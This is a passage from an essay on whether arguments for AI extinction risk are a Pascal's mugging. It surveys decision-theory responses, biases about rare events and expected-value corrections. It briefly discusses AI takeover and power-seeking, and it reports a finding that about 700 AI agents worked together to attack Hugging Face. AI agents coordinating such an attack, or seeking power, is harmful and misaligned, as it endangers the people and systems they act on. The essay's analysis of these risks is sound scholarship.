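The mugger's threat is extremely improbable. One formal version of Occam's razor assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them. But the program needs only a few more symbols to describe a vastly larger number of victims, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1. Multiplying the number of victims by that probability hardly changes the number. Yudkowsky would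 not pay, but he could not say which principle of rational choice justified refusing. He worried that an AI built to follow the mathematics literally would pay.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion.

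(1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion days = 100 days

Pascal gives up one day and gains 100 in expectation, so he hands over the wallet.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a more careful Pascal, who hears the promise before naming a probability. He says that the chance of receiving x days of bliss is 1 ÷ [10⁶ × (x + 1,000)], so the promise is worth less than a millionth of a day of bliss in expectation, however large x is. The mugger replies that 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same promise, and the expected value becomes infinite. Pascal can choose a probability that falls even faster as x grows, but his only reason for doing so is to keep his wallet.

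### The charge against AI risk

The mugging is a finite version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so terrible. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) objects that the wager gives too little weight to probability, and finds the same flaw in the belief that AI could end humanity. Being killed by superintelligent aliens would also be terrible, but that alone is no reason to plan for it.

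The comparison is still in use. In September 2026, the technology site Techdirt filed *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) under the heading "Pascal's-AI-wager". The heading fits badly, because the article reports METR's finding that about 700 AI agents had worked together to attack the website Hugging Face. The finding does not establish that AI will kill everyone, but the mugger's victim never gets evidence of this kind.

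*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) makes a more careful form of the charge against the version of the tail-risk argument that relies on a vast future. Its mugger claims no magic powers and hands Pascal some academic writing on existential risk. As Hiller and Hasan describe the argument, expected utility theory would then require people to make even their smallest decisions for the sake of humanity's long-term wellbeing. The mugger suggests that this might be a reason to abandon the theory.

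### What counts as a tiny probability

Yudkowsky has come to regret the term, because people now apply it to any appeal with high stakes, even when the probability isn't low. He thinks AI catastrophe is likely. The post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They usually answered 10%, 20% or 50%, and nobody said one in a sextillion.

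Critics may think such estimates are far too high. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, for example, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) reports the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping out humanity. Pinker is sceptical of it. But this is a dispute over evidence, and someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% can argue that 20% is a bad estimate without making the Pascalian objection that the argument rests on tiny probabilities.

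Much smaller risks can also justify precautions. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, suggests that probabilities of one in a million or more should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still train for engine failure and plan for it before every take-off. Governments look for asteroids, although the chance of one large enough to devastate the planet hitting Earth is about one in a million to one in 10 million per century.

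Lewis accepts that some of these precautions may cost too much. He says we should reject those by weighing their costs and benefits, rather than ruling them out on principle because the risk is small. Even the skeptical forecasters' estimate of a 0.12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 1,200 times his threshold for dismissing a risk as Pascalian.

### The small effect of one actor

Even if the total risk is high, the argument can rest on a tiny probability, because the chance that one person's work averts a catastrophe may be very small. Elliott Thornley, Shulman's co-author, makes this point in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026). Someone could be certain that AI will kill everyone unless it is stopped, and still have almost no chance of stopping it. Thornley thinks the chance is large enough to avoid the comparison with Pascal's mugging, because AI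 development is concentrated in a few institutions and individuals can get close to the people who make the decisions.

In the invented case, where each life is valued at $1.25 million, a research career that costs $5 million breaks even at a one in 2 billion chance of preventing extinction. The invented $100 million institute from the first section breaks even at one in 100 million. Both chances are well below Lewis's threshold.

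Voters face a similar problem. Lewis cites work suggesting that a single vote decides an election with a probability of k ÷ n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. As an illustration, suppose 50 million people vote, k is 5, and the better party would make each voter $200 better off. The chance of casting the decisive vote is one in 10 million, but the total benefit is $10 billion, so the expected benefit of one vote to the electorate is $1,000. Someone who ignored probabilities below one in a million could not count this benefit as a reason to vote.

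Lewis also considers people who don't look before crossing the road. He roughly estimates that about 2,000 pedestrians a year are injured in Britain, and supposes that each of its 70 million people crosses a road once a day. If not looking multiplies the danger by 100, each careless crossing carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. A person who ignored risks below one in 100,000 would therefore never look. But over 80 years of daily crossings, their chance of injury would reach about one in five.

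The same thing happens if many institutes work on AI safety. Ten thousand of them would cost $1 trillion. If each reduced the risk by one in 100 million and the reductions added up, the total reduction would be 0.01 percentage points, which is the break-even figure for the year's delay. It would be odd to accept the delay at that price but reject every institute because its own contribution was too small. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the comparison with Pascal is fair only if the whole effort has a tiny chance of success, because each extra dollar in any large effort has only a tiny chance of making the difference.

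However, road safety and voting are easier to assess than AI safety, because we know how looking prevents accidents and how votes decide elections. A commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* observes that in AI safety it is harder to make a difference and harder to know whether you have made one. If the 10,000 institutes all follow the same mistaken theory, their combined effect may be zero. Grouping small contributions shows that their size alone is no objection, but someone still has to show that the group would reduce the risk.

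### A chain of gambles

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) defines fanaticism, in the philosophical sense, roughly as the view that for any good outcome g and any probability p above zero, there is some better outcome g* such that a rational person must prefer a chance p of g* to the certainty of g. Ordinary expected value reasoning is fanatical if there is no limit to how good outcomes can be. The alternatives also have unattractive consequences.

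Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas demonstrate this in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a tenth of a percent, so each looks like a good deal. After 1,000 exchanges, the ticket has a 37% chance of working. After 50,000, it is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is less than one in a billion trillion, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

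Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such prospects has at least one of three defects:

- A reckless theory approves of the whole series, and so of giving up a sure good for an almost worthless chance.
- A timid theory stops somewhere. At that point it permits turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory approves of each exchange and yet denies that the last ticket is better than the first. It therefore abandons the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

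Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that recklessness is the least bad of these. He argues that opponents of fanaticism must give up either transitivity or very modest trade-offs like the devil's. They must also either judge gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let a minute difference in probability reverse their judgement. Their choices may also depend on facts they can't affect, such as how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. They may even prefer the safe option while knowing that, if they learned more about the distant past, they would prefer the gamble whatever they found.

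Wilkinson's argument makes refusing the mugger harder to defend in theory, but it doesn't make paying him more attractive. It also gives little direct support to the tail-risk argument, since people can accept a one in 1,000 reduction in risk without going near the end of the devil's series.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A natural response is to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. The mugger's promise then adds nothing to the expected value of paying him, however much he promises.

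The cutoff is hard to place. Lewis considers a probability of one in 10 billion "reasonably pascalian" and one in 100 definitely not, which leaves a gap of eight orders of magnitude. Wherever the cutoff is set, two almost identical risks on either side of it get completely different treatment.

The effect of ignoring small probabilities also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Someone could divide a 1% chance of extinction into 100,000 scenarios with different dates and sequences of events, each with a chance of one in 10 million. A rule that ignores anything less likely than one in a million would then ignore them all. More sophisticated rules ignore the least likely outcomes only up to a fixed total probability, but how people divide the outcomes can still change which ones these rules ignore.

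Tarsney considers a better version called tail discounting. It ranks all outcomes from worst to best and trims a fixed share of probability, say 0.01%, from each end, so the way people describe the outcomes no longer matters. But tail discounting still allows large sacrifices for minute reductions in a substantial risk. In the invented case, trimming 0.01% from the bad end leaves a 0.99% chance of extinction with immediate deployment and 0.89% with delay. The difference is still 0.1 percentage points, and even a difference of one in a trillion would count. If the total risk were below 0.01%, however, tail discounting would ignore it, even if a cheap measure could eliminate it.

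Petra Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities can also be exploited. Suppose a woman ignores chances below one in a million. She prefers option A, a 1.5 in a million chance of saving 10 million people, to option B, which saves 10 people for certain, because A saves 15 in expectation. Now suppose she holds A, but either option will take effect only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, A's chance of saving anyone is 0.75 in a million, so she ignores it and pays a dollar to swap A for B. If the coin lands heads, A's chance is 1.5 in a million again, and she pays another dollar to swap back. She ends up with the option she started with, two dollars poorer. She could avoid this by choosing a plan before the toss and keeping to it, but after heads she would have to turn down the option she prefers.

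Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, proposes ignoring outlandish possibilities instead of improbable ones. On his account, an outcome is outlandish if it occurs only under theories of the world in which we have almost no confidence. He imagines a warlord who offers, for pocket change, to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Snow there is very unlikely, but it would not overturn anyone's understanding of the world, so Kaczmarek would pay. He would not pay a stranger who promised to save a quadrillion people by interdimensional magic.

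An AI catastrophe does not meet that description for anyone who gives substantial credence to the view that capable systems might seek power. Kaczmarek gives the example of a person who gives equal credence to two theories of physics. If one theory implies that switching on a device in the garage would destroy the world, that person shouldn't switch it on. His proposal helps separate AI risk from magic, but it doesn't help us decide how much to give up for a very small reduction in a risk that isn't outlandish.

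### A ceiling on value

Another way to resist the mugger is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. In bounded utility theory, each further improvement adds less value as an outcome approaches the upper limit, so the mugger eventually gains almost nothing by promising more.

Wilkinson's point about ancient Egypt applies here. If past lives count towards the total, a happier past puts the world closer to the ceiling, so saving a life today adds less. Whether to accept a gamble could then depend on what archaeologists find about ancient Egypt, even though our choices can't affect the people who lived there.

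A ceiling can also make people more willing to give up a sure benefit for a small reduction in extinction risk. Tarsney considers a case where extinction is unlikely and humanity's future will otherwise be very good. If extinction has a value of 0, the ceiling is 1, and the good future is a trillionth below the ceiling, then saving one more person for certain can add at most a trillionth in that future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion adds almost a billionth, about a thousand times as much. Saving the person would add more if extinction happened anyway, but the tiny reduction in risk is still worth more overall if extinction is unlikely enough.

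Someone could avoid this by holding that value above a certain level doesn't count at all when making choices, so that, for example, no world counts as better than one with a trillion long and happy lives. Tarsney finds this implausible, because saving a life in such a world would then be worthless. None of this matters much if only people now alive count, because their number already limits the loss.

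### Small differences in probability

Tarsney thinks the debate has concentrated on the wrong kind of choice. In Bostrom's example, Pascal chooses between a sure thing and a tiny chance of a great reward. People who work on existential risk slightly change a probability that is already substantial, much as voters do when their candidate has a fair chance of winning anyway. Anyone who objects to fanaticism in the first case will probably object to it in the second, so Tarsney looks for a rule that would exclude it in both.

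Such a rule might always rank saving one more life for certain above a one-in-1,000 change in the probability of something else, however much is at stake. Tarsney proves that any rule of this kind leads to circular preferences. The following example illustrates the proof with invented numbers.

1. Imagine a wheel with 1,000 equally likely slots. Whichever slot comes up, 1,001 people are saved.
2. Change the wheel so that every slot saves one more person, but take 1,001 people away from the first slot. The rule approves, because the loss affects only a one in 1,000 chance.
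3. Make the same change for the second slot, then the third, and continue until each slot has suffered one loss.
4. Every slot has now gained 1,000 people and lost 1,001, so the wheel saves exactly 1,000 people whichever slot comes up.

Every step was acceptable under the rule, yet the result is certain to be worse than the start. To avoid this, a person must accept cyclical preferences or deny a claim as basic as that saving 1,001 people for certain is better than saving 1,000. If the rule ignored only differences in probability below one in 10¹⁵, the cycle would have at least 10¹⁵ steps, so nobody could easily exploit it. Tarsney still considers this a serious drawback.

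He prefers a middle position to fanaticism. Under this middle position, people may have no settled preference between a sure improvement and a tiny shift in probability. They can choose the sure improvement many times, as long as they treat earlier choices as binding and stop before the wheel becomes worse for certain. A donor may therefore reasonably either pay for a one in a billion reduction in extinction risk or decline to.

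Tarsney's earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), uses stochastic dominance to give people more reason to take moderate gambles. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Even a very cautious person then has reason to prefer it. A gamble seldom dominates a sure gain when the two are considered alone. But we are deeply uncertain about how much value the rest of the universe contains, and adding that uncertainty to both options can make the gamble dominant. Under suitable conditions, this supports many of the choices that expected value favours, without requiring people to pay the mugger.

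### When opposite outcomes cancel

Hiller and Hasan accept expected value reasoning but argue that Pascal has calculated it incorrectly. If he keeps his wallet, some other powerful being might reward him for refusing. That is absurdly unlikely, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The mugger has drawn attention to one possibility and left the other out of the calculation.

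Yudkowsky rejected this kind of answer in 2007. He argued that unless the two possibilities cancel exactly, even the smallest remaining difference, multiplied by a large enough number, would still determine the choice. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no evidence that favours either side overall. They add that the mugger's request counts against his claim, because a being with unlimited powers would have little need for a wallet containing 10 livres.

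Small chances of harm and benefit don't always cancel out. An unnecessary car journey has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a slight chance of making it better, but we have evidence that harm is more likely. Hiller and Hasan think some tiny risks to future people do cancel out and others may not, depending on whether we have evidence about the direction of the effect.

For AI safety, that evidence is easier to find for large effects than for tiny ones. Suppose the hypothetical institute has a 3 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction and a 2 in 100 million chance of causing it, perhaps because its results help developers build dangerous systems sooner. The net reduction of one in 100 million is just enough to break even. If the chance of causing extinction were 4 in 100 million, the institute would do more harm than good, and nobody could measure the difference. The year's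 delay raises the same problem because a pause might also backfire, but a claimed reduction of 0.1 percentage points is at least large enough for researchers to debate.

### Replacing the future with living people

To check how far an argument depends on vast stakes, a reader can estimate how much the proposed action would reduce the risk, after subtracting any chance that it would increase it. The reader can then check whether the benefit to people alive today is enough to justify the action. The table applies this test to the delay and the institute, using invented reductions in risk. The last column adds Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives.

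| Action and cost | Fall in extinction risk | Value, living people only | Value with 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year's delay, $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $12.5 million trillion |
| Year's delay, $1 trillion | 1 in 1 million | $10 billion | $12,500 trillion |
| Institute, $100 million | 1 in 1 million | $10 billion | $12,500 trillion |
| Institute, $100 million | 1 in 1 billion | $10 million | $12.5 trillion |

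If future lives are included, every action is worth far more than it costs, so readers can't use the last column to tell a promising proposal from a poor one. If only living people are counted, the first and third actions pass, and the second and fourth fail. Gowers's argument also passes, because it counts only people alive today.

The mugger does badly on this test because he can no longer raise the stakes without limit. He can threaten at most everyone now alive, a loss of $10,000 trillion at the values used here. At Pascal's odds of one in 10 quadrillion, preventing that loss is worth one dollar, which is less than the five dollars the mugger demands in Yudkowsky's story.

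A cheap action can pass the test and still depend on a very small probability. The institute passes if it reduces the risk by one in a million, but its supporters would need some evidence that its effect is that large and in the right direction. An action can also fail the test without being Pascalian. For example, the year's delay fails if AI would prevent half of all deaths, but someone might still support it for the sake of future generations. That person needs to defend the value of those generations, but a one-in-1,000 reduction in risk is no more far-fetched than many of the risks that people insure against.

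## Correcting for error and for attention to vivid scenarios

An argument that doesn't rely on tiny probabilities can still go wrong if the probabilities it does use are too high. In the invented case, the benefits of a year's delay far outweigh the harms if it reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points, but only equal them if the reduction is 0.01 points. Critics suspect tenfold overestimates like this because an AI catastrophe is frightening and easy to picture, and because people tend to act on whichever rough estimate is largest.

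### How people judge rare events

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered people a choice between 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a one in 1,000 chance of 5,000. The two are worth the same on average, but 72% took the gamble. When the same sums were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 for certain. In both cases, people gave the small chance more weight than its probability, which may help explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The choices were hypothetical, but Tversky and Kahneman (1992) report that experiments with real money confirmed the main findings.

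The 1992 paper fitted a curve to choices of this kind. On its curve for losses, a 1.0% chance gets a weight of 3.97%, and a 0.9% chance gets 3.70%. Someone who weighed extinction this way would treat the invented delay as removing 0.27 percentage points of risk instead of 0.1, and so value it at 2.7 times what they should. The delay has a tenfold margin, so it would still be worthwhile after correcting for this. Multiplying the stated probabilities by the loss avoids this error, but the probabilities themselves could still be wrong.

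Strong emotions can make people even less sensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful electric shock. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10.

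The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) calls this probability neglect. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one of two risks, with the cancer described either plainly or in gruesome detail. The last column of the table shows the average payment divided by the risk.

| Description | Risk removed | Average payment | Implied value of avoiding one death |
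|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 in 1 million | $71 | $71 million |
| Plain | 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $19 million |
| Gruesome | 1 in 1 million | $133 | $133 million |
| Gruesome | 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $24 million |

A tenfold rise in the risk raised the average payment by 173% with the plain description and 81% with the gruesome one. The gap between those percentages was not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence about emotion. It is better evidence that people barely adjust for the size of a small risk. A survey can therefore produce almost any value of a statistical life by asking about a small enough risk.

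A later test gives firmer support for the role of emotion. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as memory loss and insomnia. The students then chose between drugs with different chances of those side effects, and between gambles that replaced each side effect with the sum that student had named. They picked the option with the higher expected value 61% of the time when money was at stake and 49% of the time when side effects were. On average, they reversed their choice in 46% of the matched pairs.

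Detail can also make a story seem more likely, although every added detail is one more thing that has to come true. The best-known example concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011) reports that 85% of respondents thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Some psychologists blame the wording, since people may take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist.

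Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, also found the effect in a case where that explanation is less plausible. According to *Conjunction Fallacy*, they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events.

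A reader who estimates the probability of an AI takeover just after finishing a gripping account of one may set it too high. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps, as Carlsmith did, guards against this, although splitting the story into too many steps can push the estimate too low. Vividness can also raise the amount people would pay to insure against a risk. Sunstein cites a finding that travellers would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against every cause of loss, including terrorism.

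### Evidence that people neglect rare disasters

Other experiments suggest that people give rare disasters too little weight. According to Sunstein, many people pay little or nothing to insure against a loss if its probability is below some threshold, and far more than the expected loss if it is above. When researchers told people that a car trip carried a one in 4 million chance of death, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Two such trips a day for 60 years add up to about a 1% risk of death.

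People also respond weakly to the size of a risk reduction. In one study that Sunstein describes, participants would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, though the larger cut prevents three times as many injuries. People who respond this way may spend too much on a tiny reduction in extinction risk and too little on a large one.

Sunstein quotes a study of disaster survivors that found that ordinary people share an illusion of safety, while survivors sometimes live in almost constant apprehension. Nobody has lived through a human extinction, so few people have had the experience that would break the illusion. These results fit with most people treating AI catastrophe as impossible and a minority who think about it every day treating it as close. They don't show which group has the better estimate. Most of the results also concern what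 individuals would pay to protect themselves, whereas a government can write down its probabilities and have someone else check them.

### Shrinking a rough estimate

Even an estimate free of psychological bias may need correcting. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He had met many people who thought charities working to prevent extinction must be the best to support, because any imaginable chance of success would give them the highest expected value.

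He compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly trust the old one more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate gets this result by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time. With that formula, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

Karnofsky treats estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. He starts from a prior, meaning what someone believes before seeing the estimate, and assumes that it is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimate m arrives with an error that also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation s. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives an average of the two in which each counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance:

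adjusted value = (0 × 1 + m × 1/s²) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = m ÷ (1 + s²)

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics. If the error is as large as the estimate, then beyond a certain point a bigger claim is worth less after adjustment. The mugger in the previous section therefore weakens his case each time he raises his promise. Karnofsky contrasts this with the habit of multiplying a doubtful estimate by some small factor. A person who assumes a 99.99% chance that the estimate X is worthless still values the action at 0.0001X, so a large enough X will outweigh any alternative.

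How much this threatens the tail-risk argument depends on the prior, which is reasonable when it summarises a record of similar cases. GiveWell has such a record for aid programmes. Karnofsky reports that the more his team dug into a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they usually found. *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* also describes major problems that GiveWell found in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates. No comparable record exists for measures against extinction, because nobody has learned how much any of them achieved.

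Without a record to base it on, the choice of prior can assume the conclusion. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 puts the chance of a true value above 10 at less than one in 100 billion trillion. Someone who adopts that curve has ruled out the possibility that one action could do vastly more good than most others before looking at any evidence. Toby Ord objected in a comment on the post that neither a bell curve nor a log-normal distribution suits such extreme cases. The death tolls of wars and epidemics support his objection, since a few events account for most of the deaths, and preventing one of those events would do far more good than a typical good deed. A prior with a heavier tail would shrink a large estimate much less.

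Another commenter, David Barry, worked out how much the spread of a prior matters. He took a published estimate that one kind of health programme saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this was better than 95% of such charities. A typical charity would then spend about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

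The invented delay is just as sensitive. Suppose an analyst expects most delays to have no effect on extinction risk, with a standard deviation of σ percentage points. Supporters estimate a reduction of 0.1 points, with an error of 0.1. The adjusted reduction is then

0.1 × σ² ÷ (σ² + 0.1²)

If σ is 0.05, this comes to 0.02 points, and the delay still passes because it needs only 0.01. If σ is 0.02, it comes to 0.004 points and the delay fails. Nobody has the data to choose between these two priors.

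Four independent estimates of 0.1 points, each with the same margin of error, would raise the adjusted figure under the stricter prior from 0.004 to 0.014, enough to justify the delay. Karnofsky likewise gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. Four forecasters who have read the same essays and attend the same conferences provide much less evidence than four independent estimates would.

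The same correction applies to the benefits people would give up by waiting. No past medical advance has raised life expectancy to anywhere near Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, so the correction should lower that figure too.

Choosing among many rough estimates adds a further bias, called the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten measures are each worth 1, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 2.5, so a donor who always funds the measure with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than estimated. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) questions whether the proposed corrections, including Karnofsky's, solve the problem. They all need a prior, which the donor usually lacks.

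A similar selection effect may influence which dangers people worry about most. Researchers can often dismiss an alarming idea about the climate or asteroids by collecting data. Ideas about misaligned AI are harder to test, so more of them stay alarming. Concern about AI may partly reflect that difficulty, but unresolved doubt is still a reason for some concern.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

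An expert who calculates a risk has calculated it on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

where A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a safety report puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it is, the second term is 0.01 × 0.001. The total risk is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

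A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know lives are at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

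Expert estimates can also be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Physicists later assessed whether an American particle collider could convert the Earth into "strange matter", and put the risk below two in a billion a year, partly because natural cosmic-ray collisions had not destroyed the Moon or the stars. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected analysis still gave a very low risk.

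*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when speaking about the chance that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole. If there were only a one in a million chance that his reasoning was wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10⁻¹², which is still minute but 10²⁸ times his figure.

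Independent arguments can bring such a risk back down. Ord and colleagues praise a later study by Mangano and Steven Giddings for offering three. Mangano and Giddings argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. The Earth would be in danger only if all three arguments failed.

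The formula also gives a reason to doubt confident dismissals of AI risk. The commenter in the first section who put the risk of extinction over ten years at one in ten million would have to be extraordinarily sure of the reasoning to justify that figure. If the reasoning had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk were 1% in that case, the total risk would be at least 0.01%, a thousand times higher. But if the year's delay removed a tenth of that risk, the reduction would be 0.001 percentage points, well short of the 0.01 needed to justify the delay. Doubt about a reassuring argument can therefore be reason enough to study a risk but not to take an expensive precaution.

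Allowing for error also lowers very high estimates of risk. Suppose an argument puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 99%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 80%, and humanity's chance of survival rises from 1% to about 20%. Middling estimates change less because a flaw could push them either way. Developers' own arguments are open to the same doubt, and Anthropic raised its risk rating in August for a similar reason.

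The weakest input to all these calculations is the risk of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to estimate. They answer the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil by saying that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. The method therefore needs some plausible way for the disaster to happen, and people disagree about how plausible AI takeover is. Karnofsky argued in the comments on his post that their approach can make an overconfident claim look cautious, just as a flat discount does. Ord replied that the approach follows the ordinary rules of probability and avoids a bell-curve prior. Their dispute is therefore about which prior suits events that have never happened.

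### Whether extreme scenarios crowd out likelier harms

AI already contributes to biased decisions, fraud and fatal accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that one public database lists over 1,000 incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Many critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* cites a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Benthall complains that the warnings also distort how people respond to the extreme dangers. If people fear an engineered virus, he argues, they should be urgently strengthening public health institutions whether or not AI helps to design it.

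*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. The talk must first cause something, such as more hype and investment, and that must then draw effort away from addressing present harms. The first step is doubtful because the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. The paper gives more credit to the worry about technology executives who resist regulation while calling for self-regulation, which could well distract from present harms.

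The best direct test measures public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points.

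One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce this difference. Every group in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, so the headlines had not made extinction the main worry.

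Vivid stories can even widen the range of harms people consider. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared people who read and discussed stories about healthcare AI with people who only read them and with a control group. Three kinds of harm made up 79% of the control group's answers. By a standard measure of diversity, those answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly across five kinds of harm. The equivalent number was about eight for people who only read the stories and 13 for those who also discussed them. Readers of extinction scenarios might respond differently from readers of healthcare stories.

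*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. These are scarcer than concern, because a person can worry about two things at once but a grant spent on one research project cannot pay for another. Some evidence also suggests that extinction warnings are a poor way to win political support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that harms closer to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern.

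*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today could make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing present harms would also reduce some of the extreme risk.

Where reducing tail risk competes with addressing more immediate harms, the harms neglected as a result should count as part of its cost. The hypothetical delay is worth $10 trillion and costs $1 trillion, so it would remain worthwhile unless it displaced work worth more than $9 trillion. A $100 million institute with a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction only breaks even, so any better use of the money would count decisively against funding it. Unlike a research grant, a delay also holds off some immediate harms, because nobody can use an undeployed system to deny loans or commit fraud.

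## Choosing a decision rule: expected value, precaution or a risk limit

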